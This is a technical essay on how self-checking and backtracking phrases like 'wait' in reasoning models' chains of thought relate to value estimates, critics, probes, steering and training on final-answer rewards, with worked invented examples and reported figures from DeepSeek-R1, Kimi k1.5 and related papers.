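# Self-checking and backtracking in chains of thought, read as a model's written estimate of its own success

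## Reasoning models, value functions and the word "wait"

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Much of a chain of thought is ordinary calculation, but some of it is comment on the calculation, such as "wait, that is wrong", "let me double-check" or "this checks out". These comments look like running judgments of whether the solution will succeed. It is harder to say whether they are, and whether they have any effect. Stating the problem precisely takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

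The phrase "chain of thought" is older than reasoning models. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used it for a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to an answer. They got existing models to write such steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. This more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tried on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Scores didn't improve when the steps were replaced with a row of dots or written after the answer. The written steps therefore helped those models, though they usually went from question to answer without backtracking.

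*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how reasoning models check an interim solution and try alternatives before concluding, whereas an ordinary model that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent reasoning model, but OpenAI kept its chains of thought private. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with readable chains and downloadable weights, which is why so much of the research uses it and the smaller models derived from it.

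### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a reasoning model how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3, and it writes the following (an invented example, and far shorter than a real chain of thought):

> There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3. 50 + 33 = 83, so the answer is 83. Wait, multiples of 6 are counted twice. There are 16 of those, and 83 − 16 = 67. The answer is 67.

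The sentence that ends in 83 is an *answer proposal* because it states a candidate answer at which the model could plausibly stop. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to divide up real chains of thought. It excludes hedged guesses ("Maybe the answer is 83") and sentences that only question an answer. The model then writes "Wait, multiples of 6 are counted twice", which is a *verbal judgment* because it assesses the model's own work, and also a *re-check* because it tests an earlier step. Subtracting 16 is *backtracking*, since the model revises its answer. Stopping at 67 is *commitment*.

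A re-check usually doesn't lead to backtracking. Cheng and colleagues sampled chains from three open 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Between 84% and 89% of the chains contained only one distinct answer, yet those chains proposed it roughly five to nine times each. After a proposal that was not the last, the next word was "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or the like at least half the time. After the last proposal the figure was about 2% or less, but this contrast is partly built in, because the last proposal is by definition the one the model settled on. The 83-to-67 case, where the doubt is right and the answer changes, is therefore an exception; more often the model questions an answer and then arrives at it again. Cheng and colleagues call both cases backtracking, but using the word only when something changes distinguishes them.

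### The value of an unfinished solution

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes *answer-rewarded training*. The model attempts a problem with a known answer, a program compares its final answer with the reference, and the reward r is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Training then makes text like that in the successful attempts more probable. Nobody grades the steps in between, and a separate reward for putting the working between the right markers does not depend on what the working contains. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the data because their correctness is hard to determine. Partway through this training, an early version of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began to write "wait" much more often, though nothing rewarded the word itself.

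One reward at the end of several thousand tokens gives little indication of which tokens earned it. The classical remedy is a value function. Let the state s be the problem plus the text so far, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, define it. The *value* of s is

V(s) = E[r | s] = Pr(r = 1 | s),

the average reward over all the ways in which this model might continue from s. Because r is either 0 or 1, that average is simply the probability that the model ends with a correct answer. Value belongs to a model as much as to a text. A stronger model, handed the same half-finished solution, will generally have a higher value there.

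The value can be above zero even when the answer currently on the page is wrong, because some continuations may correct it. Suppose a model has written "so the answer is 83", the correct answer is 67, and 40 of 100 continuations from that point reach 67. The value is then 0.4. If 32 of those 40 continuations open with "Wait", and so do 6 of the 60 that fail, the value just after the word is 32/38, or about 0.84. The estimated chance of success more than doubles, even though the word expresses doubt. If "Wait" opened the same proportion of successful and failed continuations, the value would not change.

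Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, derive the general rule behind this sum from Bayes' theorem. If the next token a turns the state s into s′, then

logit V(s′) − logit V(s) = log [ Pr(a | s, r = 1) / Pr(a | s, r = 0) ],

where logit p, the log-odds, is log(p/(1 − p)). Each token is a piece of evidence about the outcome, and it shifts the value according to how much likelier it is in attempts that will succeed than in attempts that will fail. In the example the ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8, which takes the odds of success from 2:3 to 16:3.

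### Learning value, measuring it, or doing without

A *critic* is a separate learned function that estimates V(s) for each partial solution. It typically starts as a copy of the language model, modified to output a single number instead of predicting the next token. Training reduces the squared error (V̂(s) − r)², where V̂(s) is the critic's estimate and r is the reward the attempt eventually earned. Every position in an attempt has the same target, r. In the trace above, the text up to "83" gets the target 1 because the attempt succeeded, but the same text would get 0 in an attempt that stopped at 83. Over many attempts, the estimate that minimizes the squared error is the average of these targets, which is V(s).

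A long text rarely recurs word for word, so the critic has to generalise between similar texts, and it can do so badly. In one case from Wang and colleagues, a solution moves from the correct step sin² x = 0 to the false claim that x = 0 is the only solution. The probability of success, measured by running continuations, fell by 0.992 after that claim, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. In the same training run, the critic was no better than chance at judging the direction of such changes, getting it right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last.

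Running continuations gives a *sampled value*, the nearest available thing to ground truth, without any learning. One feeds the partial text back to the model, lets it write K continuations, and takes the share that end correctly. Kazemnejad and colleagues used K = 9 during training and K = 256 as a standard for judging other estimates. By that standard, their critic was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps for most of training. At a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.17 with nine continuations and 0.03 with 256, so detecting small differences in value takes many continuations. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to parts of a model's output, notes that the estimate is unbiased only for the sampling procedure in use, and that feeding text back in can differ slightly from resuming the original run.

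Many developers now train reasoning models without any critic. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, the model attempts the same problem several times and the mean reward of the group takes the critic's place as the point of comparison. Attempt i receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

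DeepSeek-R1's training used 16 attempts per problem. If 12 of the 16 succeed, the mean is 0.75, each success scores about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so in the 83-to-67 trace the mistaken sum, the "Wait" and the subtraction would all get +0.58. The group mean is a value estimated by sampling, but only for the problem before any working is written. This kind of training therefore never computes how well a half-finished solution is going. If a model trained this way has such an estimate, it has to be in the text or in the network's internal activity.

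One reason for dropping the critic was the resources it uses, since it is usually about as large as the model itself. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the extra memory at 112 gigabytes for a model of 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-AI add a reason that bears directly on "wait". The longer a model writes, the more likely it is to revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, and the less an early passage helps predict the final reward. A critic scoring "so the answer is 83" would have to predict whether the model will later correct it.

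*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still trains critics, though, alongside models of up to 397 billion parameters. At that size, it beat a modern GRPO variant on all five reported benchmarks. In one example, the critic's output rises when the solution identifies the candidate values and again when it determines the term that the question asks for. But this kind of critic is a training tool, and the finished model writes its chain of thought without it.

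### Hidden states, probes and steering

At every token, each layer of a language model computes a vector of activations, typically thousands of numbers long, called a *hidden state*. The model's choice of next token depends on these hidden states, which can also carry information that doesn't appear in the text. If the chance of success can be read from the hidden states at "83", the model has an *internal value estimate* at that point, whether or not "Wait" comes next.

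A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from hidden states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut chains of thought into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They labelled the answer in each chunk right or wrong, took the last layer's hidden state h at the end of the chunk, and trained a probe to predict from h the probability that the answer was right. The simplest version computes p = σ(w·h + b), where w is a learned list of weights, b is a learned constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe's target would be 0 at "83" and 1 at "67". This target is the correctness of the current answer, which differs from value. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments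 that altered the features probes had picked out. Some suggested that the model used those features, and others suggested that it did not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probe results as hypotheses that interventions need to confirm.

*Steering* is such an intervention. The experimenter adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs and looks at how its behaviour changes. To find a direction for confidence, Cheng and colleagues stopped chains at answer proposals and appended the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". The rating that follows is *elicited confidence*: the model gives it because a prompt asks for it, unlike the unprompted "Wait" in the trace. They averaged the hidden states of 100 high-confidence proposals, did the same for 100 low-confidence ones, and subtracted the second average from the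 first:

v = mean(h, high confidence) − mean(h, low confidence).

In one of the three models, Qwen 3 32B, adding v raised the rating by about 1.0 point and subtracting it lowered the rating by about 3.3. Steering is stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the model's activations. But it doesn't prove that the model relies on the same direction without steering, since steering can put the network into states it would seldom reach otherwise.

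Calibration and AUC are two common measures of how well a score predicts what happens. A score is *calibrated* if it matches observed frequencies, so about 80% of the partial solutions that get 0.8 should succeed. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the successes score higher in three of the four pairings, and the AUC is 0.75. Dividing all four scores by ten would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on the harder AIME. It ranked solutions almost as well as a probe trained on AIME itself, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.80, but its calibration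 error (the average gap between score and frequency) was 0.28 instead of 0.10.

### What "Wait" might be doing

In the trace, the value was 0.75 before the working began (using the GRPO example's 12 successes in 16) and 0.4 after "so the answer is 83". The next word was "Wait". This word may indicate the drop in value, as a critic's output would, or cause the correction, or both. If it indicates the drop, it should appear more often where sampled value is low and agree with any estimate a probe finds in the hidden states. If it causes the correction, the model should stop at 83 more often when an experimenter deletes the word and prevents the model from writing a similar one.

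"Wait" might also be a habit of style. Before the main training of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek had human annotators and another language model rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational first-person style that included reflection and verification, because users found it more engaging. DeepSeek-AI cautions that this vivid style may win unwarranted trust. The many re-checks that end where they began also suggest a habit of style. But *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes steering directions that induce backtracking without directly favouring words like "wait", which would be odd if backtracking were only a habit of using certain words. "Wait" could therefore be a report of low value, a cause of the correction, both, or a habit of style.

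## How a search algorithm's critic can be written as text

The case for reading "wait" as a critic's output comes largely from section 2.3 of *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The argument starts from tree search, an older problem-solving method in which an algorithm proposes partial solutions and a critic assesses them. If the critic's assessments are sentences, the record of the whole search is a single text, and a language model might learn to write such texts by itself.

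### From a search tree to a single text

Let x be the problem and z₁, z₂, … the thoughts, each a run of tokens that makes up one step of the working. A node of the search tree is a partial solution s, consisting of x and the thoughts so far. The critic v takes a node and returns feedback v(s) on how far the solution has got and whether it contains an error. The search algorithm compares the feedback on all the nodes, extends the most promising one by another thought, and repeats until it has a full solution. When a branch reaches a dead end, the algorithm goes back to an earlier node and tries a different thought.

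Now take the same search in order of time. At iteration t, the algorithm A has a history of partial solutions and feedback, and it does two things with it:

A(s_t | s₁, v(s₁), …, s_{t−1}, v(s_{t−1})) chooses where to search next, and

A(v(s_t) | s₁, v(s₁), …, s_{t−1}, v(s_{t−1}), s_t) gives feedback on the new partial solution.

The feedback can be a score or a piece of language. If it is language, s and v(s) are both strings of tokens, and the Kimi Team write both as z. The algorithm becomes A(· | z₁, z₂, …), which produces the next piece of text from all the text so far, as a language model does. The Kimi Team therefore suggest that, "if feasible", one could train a model to approximate the search instead of building a tree, with the length of the chain of thought as the search budget. In the 83-to-67 trace, the mistaken sum would be s₁, "Wait, multiples of 6 are counted twice" would be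 v(s₁), and the subtraction would lead to s₂.

In a tree search, the program calls the critic on every s to get v(s), then compares the feedback to choose the next move. When the model writes both as z, it doesn't have to assess each step or act on the assessments it writes. The main training reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't require either. The Kimi Team did fine-tune the model beforehand on a small set of chains of thought that included evaluation and reflection, so it had examples to imitate. Although text can hold a critic's output, a particular "wait" might be something else.

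Backtracking also works differently in a chain of thought. Returning to an earlier node of a search tree restores the earlier state exactly, but a chain of thought only gets longer, so a model that goes back to the count of multiples still has the mistaken 83 in its context. The Kimi Team regard this as an advantage because the model can use its failed attempts as information.

A month earlier, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, had treated the thinking of OpenAI's o1 as a form of search. In OpenAI's published examples, they classed "Let's check this with the second pair" as self-evaluation and "Wait, the correct formula is" as self-correction. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, explain why a model would need to learn this from something other than textbooks. Textbooks print proofs without the failed attempts that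 came before them, so they rarely show a search. The paper proposes training on searches written out as one sequence of text, followed by reinforcement learning.

### Ratings in words before reasoning models

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as a critic that gave its judgments in words. They tested it on the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be solved with 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. At each step, they prompted GPT-4 to propose possible next equations, and prompted it separately to rate the chance of making 24 from the remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". GPT-4 based its ratings on a few quick trials and on common sense, such as that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24. A program collected three ratings per candidate and kept the best five candidates.

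This solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4% for an ordinary chain of thought. Sampling 100 chains per game produced at least one correct solution in 49% of games. About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after the first equation, so rating early steps could help a lot.

In a depth-first version of Yao and colleagues' search, the program backtracks when a state's rating falls to a fixed threshold. For tasks where success is hard to rate directly, such as writing a coherent passage, GPT-4 instead compares several candidates and votes for the best. In both cases, code outside the model acts on the judgment, so the code determines what happens after a rating of "impossible". A reasoning model has no such code between its comments and its next step.

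The Kimi Team cite *Generative Verifiers* (2024) on feedback in language. In that paper, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained a model to write a critique of a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution's answer is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 critiques. In one example, a solution overlooks the word "each" and so counts two $10 subscriptions as one. A conventional verifier, which outputs only a number, gave this solution 0.999, while the verifier that writes critiques identified the error and gave it 0.0015. Using a critique-writing verifier to choose among several candidate answers raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. These verifiers learn from examples labelled correct or incorrect, and they judge finished solutions, so they are a precedent for putting a judgment into words but not for estimating the value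 of an unfinished solution.

### The argument against a value network

The Kimi Team trained their model without a critic, partly for efficiency and partly because they hypothesised that a critic might do harm. Suppose the model has a partial solution s and two possible next steps, a, which leads directly to the correct answer, and b, which contains an error. An oracle critic, one that knows every value exactly, would assign a lower value after b. Training with a critic normally credits a step with its *advantage*, the change in value V(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the partial solution after the step, so b would receive a penalty. Yet a model that takes b and then recovers has practised trial and error, which it will need on harder problems. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the whole attempt counts as a success, including the error and the recovery.

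The size of the penalty depends on how well the model recovers. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the model takes a and b equally often and succeeds 95% of the time after a. If it succeeds only 5% of the time after b, then V(s) is 0.5 and b's advantage is −0.45. If it succeeds half the time after b, V(s) is 0.725 and the advantage is −0.225. If it succeeds as often after b as after a, there is no penalty. *SCAN* (2025), on learning from sampled continuations, points out that such scores measure the potential of the model completing the solution, not whether the step is correct.

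A more serious problem with the argument is that dropping the critic doesn't remove the penalty. For the model that recovers half the time, we can compare each attempt's final reward with a fixed baseline of 0.725. An attempt that goes through b and recovers gets 1 − 0.725 = +0.275, and one that goes through b and fails gets 0 − 0.725 = −0.725. The average is −0.225, the same as the oracle would have given. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that value estimates act as a baseline and leave the expected objective unchanged.

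The oracle does change the noise and how credit is divided within an attempt. When the model takes b and recovers, the oracle assigns −0.225 to the error and +0.5 to the recovery. Without a critic, both get +0.275. The oracle therefore discourages the error and gives the recovery more credit, so it is hard to see how it would stop a model from learning to recover.

This arithmetic assumes exact values and a plain form of reinforcement learning, which the Kimi Team's update only approximates. It also doesn't refute part of their argument. A precise critic might eliminate errors from the training attempts sooner, leaving the model fewer to practise on, and the Kimi Team say they care more about performance on new problems than accuracy on the training problems. Experiments would be needed to show whether practising on more errors helps the model with new problems.

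Their objection is stronger against a *process reward model*, which scores whether each step is correct. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) scores each step by the probability that it is correct given that all the earlier steps are, and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. One bad step brings the product close to zero, so the 83-to-67 trace would get a very low score even though it ends at the right answer. An oracle critic would assign it a high value by the end.

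Experiments since then suggest that critics fell out of use mostly because they were hard to train. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, reports that a standard critic-based method scored 5 on the AIME 2024 competition with a 32-billion-parameter model, while a repaired version scored 60.4, over ten points more than the leading method without a critic. One fault was that the final reward faded before it reached much earlier tokens. A common setting multiplied it by 0.95 for every token, which left about 0.006 of it after a hundred tokens. *VAPO* combines several improvements, some unrelated to the critic, so the ten-point gain can't all be attributed to the critic.

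Shan and colleagues varied only how advantages were estimated, using an 8-billion-parameter model and six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO averaged 50.2%, a conventional critic 50.4% and a better critic 51.9%. The gains are small, but they are evidence against the idea that an accurate critic would do harm. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), which describes a model trained without a critic, lists as a core unsolved problem that every token in a reasoning step receives the same credit.

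### What a judgment might be a judgment of

A verbal judgment could express at least four things: whether a step is correct, how confident the model is in an answer, the value of the current state, or whether revising would be better than continuing. At the line "so the answer is 83", the step is wrong, the proper confidence in 83 is zero, the value is 0.4 and revising is better. "Wait" would fit all four judgments. Elsewhere, a step can be correct while the value is low, as when a line of algebra is right but belongs to an approach that the model will never manage to finish.

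The difference between correctness and value caused trouble for Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), as they report in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They wanted a model that could detect wrong steps, and at first they labelled the training data by running eight continuations from each step. Under one of their rules, a step counted as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. For the step "so the answer is 83", each continuation has a 0.4 chance of recovering, so the rule would label the mistake as correct with probability 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%.

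Their results show the confusion. On a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, a model trained on 860,000 examples labelled by continuations scored 40.1 out of 100, and one trained on 264,000 examples labelled by people scored 56.5. The first model was slightly better at choosing the best of eight finished solutions (65.9% against 64.9%). They also discarded every step after the first error because they considered its validity irrelevant. Recovery happens in those steps, so a scorer trained without them learns nothing about it.

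### Backtracking depends on a difference

Whether a model should backtrack depends on the comparison. Let V(revise) be the value once the model has begun to check or revise, and V(continue) the value if it carries on as before. Revising pays when

V(revise) − V(continue) > c,

where c is the cost of the extra text in the same units. The value of the current state, V(s), is an average of the two, weighted by how often the model does each. The average alone does not reveal the gap.

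This is a special case of an older rule from *metareasoning*, the study of how to decide what to think about. *Learning to select computations* (2017) takes the rule from Russell and Wefald (1991). A computation's value is how much it is expected to improve a decision, minus a penalty for doing it, and stopping has a value of zero. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to chains of thought, so a model should stop thinking when no further computation has a positive value.

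Two invented cases show how far the gap can depart from the level.

A check can be worth making even when a model is already likely to succeed. For example, a model partway through a solution might have a 0.90 probability of success if it continues and 0.95 if it first checks its work. The check is worth making if the 0.05 gain matters more than the time it takes.

A check can be useless even when the value is low. If a problem is too hard for the model, its probability of success may be 0.05 whether it continues or checks, because the check would repeat the same misunderstanding. Checking would then add text without improving the chance of success.

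Reading "wait" as a sign of low value would get these cases backwards. Something like the low-value case does occur in real chains of thought. Cheng and colleagues noticed that models sometimes end with a resigned remark about how long they have spent, then settle for an answer. They suggest that high confidence may be sufficient but not necessary for a model to commit to an answer.

In the 0.90 and 0.95 case, a check that only ever turns wrong answers into right ones changes 5 answers in 100 and leaves the other 95 as they were. So a re-check that changes nothing may still have been worth making. There is less justification for arriving at the same answer five to nine times, since each check should leave fewer errors for the next one to find.

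The fixed threshold in Tree of Thoughts makes sense if revising leads to about the same value everywhere, because then a low V(continue) always means a large gap between the value of revising and the value of continuing. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) describes a related result by Hammar and colleagues, who treat self-refinement as a problem of when to stop and derive a threshold that stays the same however many rounds remain. It also cites evidence from Fan and colleagues that when reasoning models divide a shared token budget among tasks, they respond only weakly to how many points each task is worth. Real models may therefore not follow the rule closely.

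### The trace with values attached

The table gives invented sampled values for the 83-to-67 trace, using the earlier figures of 0.75, 0.40 and 0.84.

| Text so far ends with | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| the problem | 0.75 | |
| "50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3" | 0.78 | +0.03 |
| "so the answer is 83" | 0.40 | −0.38 |
| "Wait" | 0.84 | +0.44 |
| "multiples of 6 are counted twice" | 0.96 | +0.12 |
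| "83 − 16 = 67" | 0.99 | +0.03 |
| "The answer is 67", and the model stops | 1.00 | +0.01 |

The 0.40 success rate is an average over two groups of continuations. The 38 that began with "Wait" succeeded at a rate of 0.84, while 8 of the other 62 succeeded, a rate of 0.13. The difference is 0.84 − 0.13 = 0.71.

Now suppose the model had reached 67 and written "Wait, let me check that" instead of stopping. Stopping is worth exactly 1 because 67 is correct. Checking might be worth 0.99, since a few continuations will replace the right answer with a wrong one, so the gap is −0.01. "Wait" goes with a small loss here, but with a large gain in the earlier case. An experimenter can measure both gaps by adding "Wait" to one copy of the text and a likely alternative to another, then sampling continuations from each.

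The model doesn't know that 83 is worth 0 and 67 is worth 1. When it has just proposed an answer, its confidence in that answer is its best estimate of the value of committing. The comparison also requires an estimate of what further work would achieve, which a rating of the answer doesn't include.

### Critics and comments compared

A spontaneous verbal judgment differs from a critic's output in several ways, even if both concern the same partial solution.

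| | Critic used in training | Rating in the Game of 24 by Yao and colleagues | Spontaneous verbal judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | every token | every candidate step | wherever the model writes one |
| Scale | a number | "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" | none fixed |
| Training target | the eventual reward | none; GPT-4 only follows a prompt | none of its own; the reward is for the final answer |
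| Who decides when to judge | the training program | the search program | the model |

For someone reading the text, the biggest problem is that the model doesn't comment on every step. A critic's output of 0.9 is informative, but if a model writes no comment, the value may be high, or low with nothing better to try, or the model may not have assessed the step. The lack of a scale is easier to deal with. "Hmm" and "this is definitely wrong" don't correspond to known probabilities, but a researcher can estimate from many chains how often each one precedes success.

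A language model can put a value estimate into words if it is trained to. The better critic that Shan and colleagues built is a language model that reads a partial solution, reasons about it in writing and then rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its reward is 1 − (r − v̂)², where r is the outcome and v̂ is the rating rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the reward is highest when the rating matches the outcome. After training, an 8-billion-parameter critic had a mean squared error of 0.051 against sampled values. GPT-5, which they only prompted, had an error of 0.129, or 0.164 without information about the model whose work it was judging. Mathematical ability was evidently not enough, because value depends on what the model being judged will do next. A reasoning model has an advantage when commenting on its own work because it is the model being judged, but its comments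 never had a training target like this one.

### When reflection beats starting again

A model that has gone wrong could also discard the attempt and start over. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) gives a formal condition under which reflecting on failed attempts works better than starting over. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, a fresh attempt succeeds with probability 0.8⁵⁰, about one in 70,000. The number of fresh attempts needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

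In their model of reflection, the failed attempts stay in the context. After each failure the model marks one step as wrong, and every mark makes that step less likely next time by a factor of e^(−η). The crucial requirement is that reflection finds the *earliest* wrong step with probability at least p, once the model has made the same mistake m times. Then the number of attempts needed to succeed with probability 1 − δ is at most about

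(n × W × m) + (n × W / pη) log(1/γ) + (1/p²) log(1/δ),

ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of steps, W the number of options at each step, and γ the smallest chance the model ever gives to a correct next step. This grows polynomially with n, because ruling out an early step rules out everything that could have followed it.

If reflection finds only late mistakes, the advantage disappears. Wolf and colleagues prove that when reflection catches errors in the first half of an n-step solution only after eliminating all those in the second half, the chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve for 2^(n/2) attempts. With 50 steps, that is over 33 million. On their account, a mistaken "this checks out" is more dangerous than a mistaken "wait", because approving a wrong step makes that step more likely and always lowers the chance of success, while some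 false alarms only slow the search down.

The theorem gives a formal condition, but only for an idealized model that never resumes from a branch it has marked as wrong. Wolf and colleagues found that real reasoning models do return to such branches, and that the resulting loops account for many failures. They also used sampling to estimate a small DeepSeek model's chance of success at points along its chains of thought on AIME 2025. Most self-corrections changed that chance only a little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal. A jump like the one from 0.40 to 0.84 would be one of those few.

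The theorem requires the model to locate an error, not to estimate value. For example, "multiples of 6 are counted twice" locates an error in the sum. A model could do this without estimating its chance of success, so evidence that self-checking helps is not yet evidence that the model is estimating value.

### Four conditions

For verbal judgments to do a critic's job, and for a person to be able to use them that way, four things have to be true:

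1. The words predict success. They carry information about V(s), or about the gain from revising, beyond what the difficulty of the problem already gives.
2. The words report an internal estimate. If the hidden states contain an estimate of success, the words change when it changes.
3. The words influence the next step. Deleting or altering a comment changes whether the model backtracks or commits.
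4. The words are complete enough to inspect. A comment appears wherever an assessment alters the course of the solution, so that a reader can also draw conclusions from its absence.

Any of these can fail while others hold. A comment might accurately predict failure but have no effect on what the model writes next. Or every written "wait" might lead to a useful revision, while the model abandons whole approaches elsewhere without comment.

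## What training on final answers teaches a model to say

Rewarding a model only for its final answers can change how often and where it writes "wait" or "this checks out," even though the reward does not depend on whether the doubt was warranted or the claim was true.

### How one reward reaches every word

The usual training method is the *policy gradient*. After each attempt, it changes the network's weights in the direction

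A × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to token aₜ after the text sₜ, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and A is the attempt's score. A positive score makes every token in the attempt more probable in its context, and a negative score makes every token less probable. In the 83-to-67 trace, one update therefore reinforces the mistaken sum as much as the "Wait" that led to its correction.

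Over many attempts, the two come apart. Suppose the model has just written "so the answer is 83" and writes "Wait" next with probability p. Let V(wait) be the value after "Wait" and V(other) the average value after anything else. The average push on the raw score that determines the probability of "Wait" is then proportional to

p(1 − p) × (V(wait) − V(other)).

The earlier figures, p = 0.38, V(wait) = 0.84 and V(other) = 0.13, give a push of about +0.17. The group mean that GRPO subtracts cancels out of this average, leaving the gain from revising, V(revise) − V(continue), with the cost c set to zero. Training on final answers therefore favours "Wait" where revising helps, whether or not the value there is low.

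If a model that has reached 67 is equally likely to succeed with or without another check, the bracket is zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the check, and an existing habit of checking can persist. The network also uses the same weights in every context, so reinforcing "Wait" after a wrong 83 may make it more likely after a correct 67. This could explain many of the re-checks that change nothing.

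Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Inherited, Not Invented* that training strengthens the link between "wait" and a useful next move, which is different from the link between an error and "wait". They also consider that "wait" may be a ritual like those of B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which repeated whatever they happened to be doing when food arrived.

Training penalises a false "this checks out" only if the final answer is wrong. If the model approves a wrong step but later corrects it and gets the right answer, the update reinforces the false approval along with everything else it wrote. Training doesn't reward candour either. Two failed attempts at the same problem get the same negative score, even if one ends "this checks out" and the other ends "I doubt this is right". Training rewards Shan and colleagues' critic for ratings that match the outcome, but it doesn't reward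 the model for comments that do, so any accuracy in these comments has to be a by-product of getting answers right.

### What a needless check costs

A length penalty changes this. If the reward is r − βL, where L is the number of tokens and β is a small constant, a check of n tokens increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than βn. With β = 0.0001, a 50-token check has to add at least 0.005. This gives c a definite value. The penalty should remove checks that almost never find anything, so the remaining ones would be better evidence that revision was worthwhile. But it applies only to written tokens, so it also favours a model that checks its work without writing anything, and we could then infer less from the absence of a "wait".

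Length can affect training even without an explicit penalty on it. Most training runs set a maximum length, and an attempt that reaches it before giving an answer gets no reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO also treats long and short attempts differently, because its published formula divides each attempt's total contribution by the attempt's length. A failure that scores −1.73 puts about −0.0035 on each token if it is 500 tokens long, but only about −0.0009 if it is 2,000 tokens long, so a failing model can dilute the penalty on each token by writing more. Successful attempts get a stronger push per token when they are short.

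Liu and colleagues argue that the bias from dividing by length may account for some of the lengthening of responses that researchers often take as a sign that a model is learning to reflect. When they removed that division, along with the division by the standard deviation, incorrect responses stopped growing steadily longer and the model's accuracy held up.

### The counts from DeepSeek-R1-Zero

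DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of "wait" becoming common during training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that counts of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Over the full 10,400 steps, the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In the example that made the run famous, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" partway through an equation, then goes back to the start of its working.

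The counts are consistent with the incentive described above, but they don't isolate its effect. The list of words includes "but" and "however", which have many uses besides reflection. Kou and colleagues note that the counts are not adjusted for the amount of text, and the responses were getting longer throughout. At step 8,200, close to when "wait" spiked, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may therefore explain some of the spike.

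*SRPO* (2025) similarly reports that reflection, correction and backtracking gradually became more frequent during training, although its list of hesitation words also includes "but" and "maybe". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes Xie and colleagues' replication of R1-Zero's training, in which the model developed complex self-correction without the "Wait, wait" phrasing, so a model can evidently learn to backtrack without announcing it.

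### What the model could do before

The formula also shows why the starting model matters. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.38 and everything else is the same, the push is about 240 times weaker. If the model never writes the word, there is nothing to reinforce. Training on final answers should therefore amplify existing habits more readily than it creates new ones.

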